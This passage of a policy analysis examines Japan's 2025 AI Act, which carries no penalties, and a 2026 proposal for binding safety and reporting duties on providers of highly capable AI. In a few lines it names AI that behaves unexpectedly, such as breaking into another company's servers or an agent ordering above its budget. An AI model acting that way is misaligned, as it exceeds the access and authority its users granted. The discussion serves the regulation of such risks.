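The obvious objection to the Act is that it has no force. A comparison with the proposal of February 2024 shows how much had gone:

| | Draft of February 2024 | Act of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Designated developers of foundation models | All businesses that develop, provide or use AI |
| Their duties | Seven safety duties and regular reports | Try to use AI actively; cooperate with government measures |
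| The state's powers after an incident | Demand reports and inspect premises | Analyse the case, give guidance and ask for cooperation |
| Consequence of refusing | Fines or criminal penalties | No penalty |

Defenders of the Act reply that Japan's enforceable rules are in other laws. *Japan's Agile AI Governance in Action*, a later CSIS paper, describes the approach as promoting AI broadly while applying existing laws to concrete risks and updating them where necessary. Habuka thinks this is reasonable because AI mostly amplifies old dangers and creates few new ones. But relying on existing laws leaves the same gap as METI's sector-by-sector approach of 2021, since a general-purpose language model may have no industry regulator.

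The study group argued more directly that a law without penalties still has some effect because it states what companies must do. It believed Japanese companies take legal compliance so seriously that strict rules might frighten them away from new research. If so, stating their duties might be enough, much as Yoshinaga had argued about guidelines.

But the group also observed that foreign companies supply most of the generative AI used in Japan, and that some of them might be hard to reach. It recommended considering rules that expressly included them. Article 7 is broad enough to cover foreign companies, but the Act does not mention them or provide a way to make them comply. The assumption about Japanese business culture is therefore least useful for the developers of the most widely used models. Habuka, who broadly supports the lighter approach, also warns that companies that cooperate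 could be criticized for what they disclose, while those that refuse escape scrutiny.

In the earlier example, a developer refuses to give officials its records after its model has injured several people. The Act does not require the developer to report the accident on its own initiative. Once officials hear of the injuries, they can study the case under Article 16. The developer might object that an honest mistake is not a wrongful or inappropriate use of AI, but the objection would probably not stop the inquiry, because the article also allows other studies that help to promote AI. The headquarters could ask for the records directly under Article 25.

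By refusing, the developer would arguably break its duty to cooperate under Article 7, whereas in 2024 refusing would only have gone against voluntary guidance. The practical result is much the same, though, because the Act gives officials no power to search the developer's offices, fine it or order it to hand over the records. They could offer guidance, which the developer could also ignore, or warn the public and perhaps name the developer. The developer could keep the records unless officials obtained them under another law, which might be possible if the accident involved a medical device or a suspected crime.

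## How the Act has worked, and the 2026 proposal for binding duties

The Act came fully into force on 1 September 2025, according to the Cabinet Office's page on the law. By the end of that year, the government had issued the guidelines and plan that the Act requires. By November 2026, a working group under the Cabinet Office was proposing penalties, partly because some companies had not cooperated with the government's inquiries.

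### The guidelines and two plans

The government issued the appropriateness guidelines in December 2025 under Article 13. They recommend that organisations manage the risks of AI from development through to use, but impose no duties or penalties. In *Still no fines, still no mandates*, the law firm Clifford Chance (2026) notes that many of their main elements match foreign rules, including the EU's AI Act. The firm also thinks that following the guidelines may help a company if an AI incident leads to scrutiny of its directors. That gives directors a reason to manage their AI systems well, but much less reason to tell officials about an accident that nobody else has noticed.

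The government approved the first AI Basic Plan on 23 December 2025, according to White & Case's *Japan's first AI legislation becomes law*. The Cabinet Office's draft outline of the plan had four policy areas: using AI, developing it, governing it and adapting society to it. Governance had the smallest budget, at 1.1 billion yen, but the plan did include some precautions, quoted in an April 2026 Cabinet Office discussion paper. AISI was to double its staff immediately, using the much larger British institute as a benchmark, and ministries were to examine who should be liable when AI causes damage.

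Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi had already asked for a fuller plan by the summer, and the AI Strategic Headquarters agreed on a draft on 10 July 2026. In a statement that day, Takaichi promised public and private investment in robots and in AI built for particular industries. She also named cyberattacks as a new risk, and promised to keep reviewing the Act and to strengthen AISI so that the government could evaluate highly capable AI itself.

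The Japan Association of New Economy (2026), a business federation, complained that companies had less than a week to comment on the second plan. It had made a similar complaint about the appropriateness guidelines, and asked for about a month. Time to comment matters more for voluntary rules than for binding ones, because voluntary rules depend on companies thinking them sensible.

In August 2026 the government asked AI companies to disclose their training data, but the Act gives it no power to compel them.

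### What the adoption figures can show

In October 2026, the Cabinet Office gave its AI expert panel new figures on generative AI use from a web survey of 96,156 workers, the news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026) reported in *Government AI Panel Presents Draft Vision for 2030*. About 47 percent of workers in information and communications said their employer had introduced generative AI, allowed volunteers to use it or was testing it. The share was 39 percent in finance, 31 percent in manufacturing and 26 percent in government. It was much lower in industries with severe labour shortages, at 18 percent in construction, 12 percent in transport and 9 percent in health and care.

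These figures cannot show any effect of the Act. The survey took place in July 2025, about a month after parts of the law came into force and before the headquarters, the guidelines or the plan existed. The figures are also hard to compare with the 47 percent of companies in the Cabinet Office's outline of the bill, because the July survey counted workers.

The panel also saw more recent data, from February 2026, on the use of Anthropic's model Claude. Japanese use was above the world average in computing and office jobs, and below it in transport and food service. Officials cautioned that these data do not measure AI adoption in general.

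The July 2025 survey could serve as a baseline for later ones, but a rise in use would not prove that the Act had worked, since AI models improved rapidly over the same period. A comparison with similar countries would help. A separate working group is to choose indicators for the AI Basic Plan by March 2027, and is considering how to measure changes in how organisations work, as well as how many use AI.

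### Inquiries under Article 16

Article 16 lets the government study AI harms and give companies guidance. The first AI Basic Plan named deepfakes as a subject for these studies. In the April 2026 paper, officials also wanted AISI to give technical support to inquiries into intellectual property infringement and into discrimination in education and recruitment.

In November the working group reported that some businesses had not cooperated with inquiries under the article. It did not identify the businesses or the inquiries, as Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026) pointed out in *Outline of AI Act Review Limits Penalties to Refusing Reports or Orders*, so outsiders cannot tell whether the companies were Japanese or foreign, or whether a company ignored a routine questionnaire or hid the cause of an accident.

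This evidence is thin, but it bears directly on the 2025 law's assumption that companies would cooperate because the law called for it. The study group that prepared the Act wanted binding rules only where voluntary effort would fail, and that now seems to be the case for at least some companies.

Members of the working group raised further problems at their first meeting on 28 October. According to the minutes, which do not name the speakers, one member thought voluntary information-gathering worked in some places but not in others. Another doubted whether officials could use Article 16 to ask for reports when harm was only likely, because the article refers to cases where someone's rights have already been harmed. Members also noted that laws for particular industries mostly apply when a company uses AI, so they do not cover developing and testing models.

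### The working group's proposal

The working group has seven members, including a representative of the business federation Keidanren. Three of the others, Keiji Tonomura, Naoto Ikugai and Atsushi Okada, helped write the stricter draft law of February 2024. Like that draft, the new proposal focuses on a few powerful systems and includes the power to demand reports.

The group's secretariat first divided AI into four categories by capability and risk. In its paper of 11 November, it found a strong need for new binding rules in only one of them, according to *AI Act Review Considers Safety Duties and Orders Backed by Penalties* (Nihon Jiji Shimbun, 2026).

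| | Specified risks | Other risks |
|---|---|---|
| AI above a capability threshold | New binding rules | Existing laws and guidelines |
| Other AI | Existing laws and guidelines | Existing laws and guidelines |

The specified risks are those in which AI could seriously disrupt society. Someone might use it for a cyberattack or for terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, or the AI might behave in a way its provider did not expect. For example, the new rules would apply if a highly capable model helped a criminal shut down a power grid. If the same model unfairly rejected job applicants, existing law, rather than the new rules, would have to deal with it.

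The group's outline of 18 November contains five legal provisions:

- **Safety measures:** providers of the AI services covered must take steps to protect people from the specified risks.
- **Reports:** providers must report serious harm, and the government may also demand reports.
- **Recommendations and orders:** officials may recommend safety measures, and then order them.
- **Penalties:** a provider may face a penalty for breaching a reporting duty or an order.
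- **AISI:** the institute, which already evaluates the safety of models, gets a larger role.

The Japanese news agency Kyodo gave examples of the safety measures in a report that the Chinese technology site IT Home (2026) relayed on 29 November. A company would have to make its AI refuse questions about how to carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, and prevent the AI from unexpectedly breaking into another company's servers.

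The penalties would be indirect. If a provider's model readily explained how to make a biological weapon, officials would first recommend that the company correct the failure. If the company ignored the recommendation, they could order it to act, and only a company that defied the order would face a penalty. A demand for information would involve fewer steps, because refusing to report could itself lead to a penalty.

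The outline does not make clear whether a company could be penalized for failing to report an incident before officials ask about it. The list of provisions attaches penalties to any breach of the reporting duty, which would seem to cover this case. Elsewhere the group describes penalties only for companies that do not respond when officials ask for a report or recommend a measure. The final bill will need to settle the question.

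The group took for granted that foreign services would come under the rules if people in Japan use them to "a certain extent". It saw less reason to impose the same duties on companies that build another firm's model into their own products if the law already requires the model's provider to make it safe. It also considered exempting specialised services that pose little risk by design.

Government officials outlined the draft bill at a meeting on 27 November. They aim to complete it early and submit it to parliament, according to a report by the news agency Jiji Press on Nippon.com, *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026). The outline does not specify a date for the bill, the type or maximum amount of the penalties, or how far AISI's role will grow.

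The capability threshold is also undecided, and it may be the hardest part to write. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took at least 10^25 calculations, and California sets its threshold for "frontier" models at 10^26. One member of the group argued that developers will need less computing power over time, so Japan should also measure what a model can do. Measuring capability would track the danger more closely, but a company may not know how capable a model is until it has trained and tested it, whereas it can count the calculations in advance.

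### Arguments for and against binding duties

The group mainly argues that the government needs information quickly when AI has caused serious harm or may be about to. Concern about cyberattacks, weapons and unexpected behaviour had grown since the Act passed, and no industry regulator was responsible for the companies that provide the models. California and the EU had already imposed duties on developers. If Japan did nothing, it would still be waiting for information that foreign authorities could demand, as the LDP's advisers had described in 2024.

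This is a strong argument for reporting duties. The argument for safety duties is less direct, because the government could learn about a dangerous model without having the power to correct it. But discovering a serious fault would be of little use if the provider could refuse to fix it, so it seems reasonable to add some power to give orders.

The working group heard from six companies on 11 November: NTT, Sakana AI, SB Intuitions, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The Cabinet Office did not publish the papers from Sakana AI and OpenAI. The published papers include three rather different positions.

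Anthropic supported binding rules for developers of the most advanced models and considered AI companies' voluntary efforts insufficient. It suggested that developers report serious incidents and produce a risk report every six months. It also wanted countries to accept the same evaluation and report, and asked Japan to count reports under the Hiroshima process towards the legal duty. This would save companies work, but the Hiroshima reports are general and unverified, and could hardly replace a report on a particular accident.

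Google warned against a rigid approach and opposed duties that apply before a company releases a model. If Japan did require incident reports, Google wanted them to fit the existing system for cyber incidents and to cover mainly cases that had caused serious harm in Japan. Avoiding duplicate reports is sensible, but limiting them mainly to harm that had already occurred in Japan would remove much of their benefit. If a model had nearly caused a disaster, or had caused one abroad, Japanese officials would want to know before it happened in Japan. Google also asked for the same safety standards for every provider, regardless of its size, its nationality or whether it publishes its model's weights.

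SB Intuitions, a Japanese developer owned by SoftBank, wanted officials to request only the information they needed and to protect trade secrets. It was most concerned that if the rules did not cover foreign competitors' services run from abroad, only Japanese companies would bear the cost of safety.

The outline of 18 November reflects several of these requests. The group wanted to align the rules with those abroad, protect trade secrets, avoid duplicate paperwork and cover foreign services. Some members feared that companies would hold back if they could not tell whether the law applied to them, so the group called for clear criteria. A vague threshold would deter companies more than a strict one, since even those with harmless products might need legal advice.

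SB Intuitions' concern about foreign companies is harder to address. The law can formally cover a foreign provider, but Japan may struggle to collect a fine from a company with no staff or property in the country. Enforcement would be easier against the largest American developers, because several have offices in Japan and customers they could lose there. Members also raised the problem of models with published weights, which anyone can download and run. Officials may not know who developed such a model, so they would have nobody to send an order to.

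The opposite objection is that indirect penalties are too slow. A provider could release a poorly protected model, wait until officials notice, and then correct it without paying a fine. Members mentioned emergency orders and direct penalties at their first meeting, but the group chose indirect penalties. These are fair while nobody can say exactly which safety measures are sufficient, because a company learns what the government expects before it can be punished. They work less well for a cyberattack that is over in a few hours.

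### The developer that refuses, under the proposal

In the earlier example, the developer refuses to give officials its records after the chatbot's advice on cleaning products injures several people. Under the proposal, the outcome would depend on the kind of harm as well as the refusal.

The developer's model might well be capable enough, and popular enough in Japan, for the new rules to cover it. But a few injuries from bad household advice would probably not count as serious disruption to society, and they involve no cyberattack or terrorism. The accident would then fall under "other risks", so officials would have to rely on Article 16 again, and the developer could still refuse without a penalty.

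If the same model instead helped a criminal disable several hospitals' computers, the developer would have to report the incident. If officials learned of it from the hospitals and demanded a report, the developer could face a penalty for refusing. Officials could also recommend better safeguards, order the developer to adopt them and penalise it for disobeying. A developer abroad would have the same duty, though the penalty might be hard to enforce.

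Under the new rules, the software firm that built the chatbot would probably have lighter duties than the developer, or none. The stores that use the chatbot would have no duties, since Kyodo reports that the penalties would not apply to users of AI.

### Removing legal obstacles to AI

While the working group was drafting new duties, other parts of the government were looking for existing rules to remove. According to Nihon Jiji Shimbun, an AI and Digital Reform Promotion Council first met on 22 October 2026, and companies had until 30 October to name rules that hindered them. At the meeting, Chief Cabinet Secretary Minoru Kihara told ministers to re-check their earlier review of rules that require analogue methods.

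Some of these reforms concern work that only licensed professionals may do. An expert panel that first met on 24 November is considering how much of this work AI could take over, and who is responsible for contracts an AI agent makes, for instance when it places an order above its budget. The panel planned to settle its basic approach by the end of the year. On 27 November, the government's Regulatory Reform Promotion Council took up AI in the licensed professions, along with self-driving taxis, and it expects to report around May 2027, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026) in *Regulatory Reform Council Begins Work in Five Groups*.

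The government regards the two policies as compatible. At the October meeting, Kihara asked the same minister, Toshiharu Furukawa, both to review the Act and to write principles for regulatory reform. The working group also thought it inappropriate to regulate AI development or use as such, and saw no need to change the policy of promotion. The LDP's *AI White Paper 2.0* (2026) has a section on moving from "the strength of regulation" to "the design of trust".

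The government is mostly right. A hospital that wants to use AI for paperwork gains nothing from a model that can help attack its computers, and a duty on a few large providers does not stop a builder or a tax office from adopting AI. Timing creates a smaller tension, because the reform principles were due by the end of December but Kihara put off the wider work on AI governance until after the New Year. Work on amending the Act was already under way, however.

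The policies could conflict over the risks that the amendment leaves out. The working group relies on existing laws to deal with ordinary harms, and the reform drive is changing some of those laws. If the government allowed AI to give tax advice without a licensed accountant and the advice was wrong, the amendment would not apply, because bad tax advice is not one of the specified risks. The client could no longer complain about an accountant, who could have lost their licence, and would need to hold some other person or company responsible.
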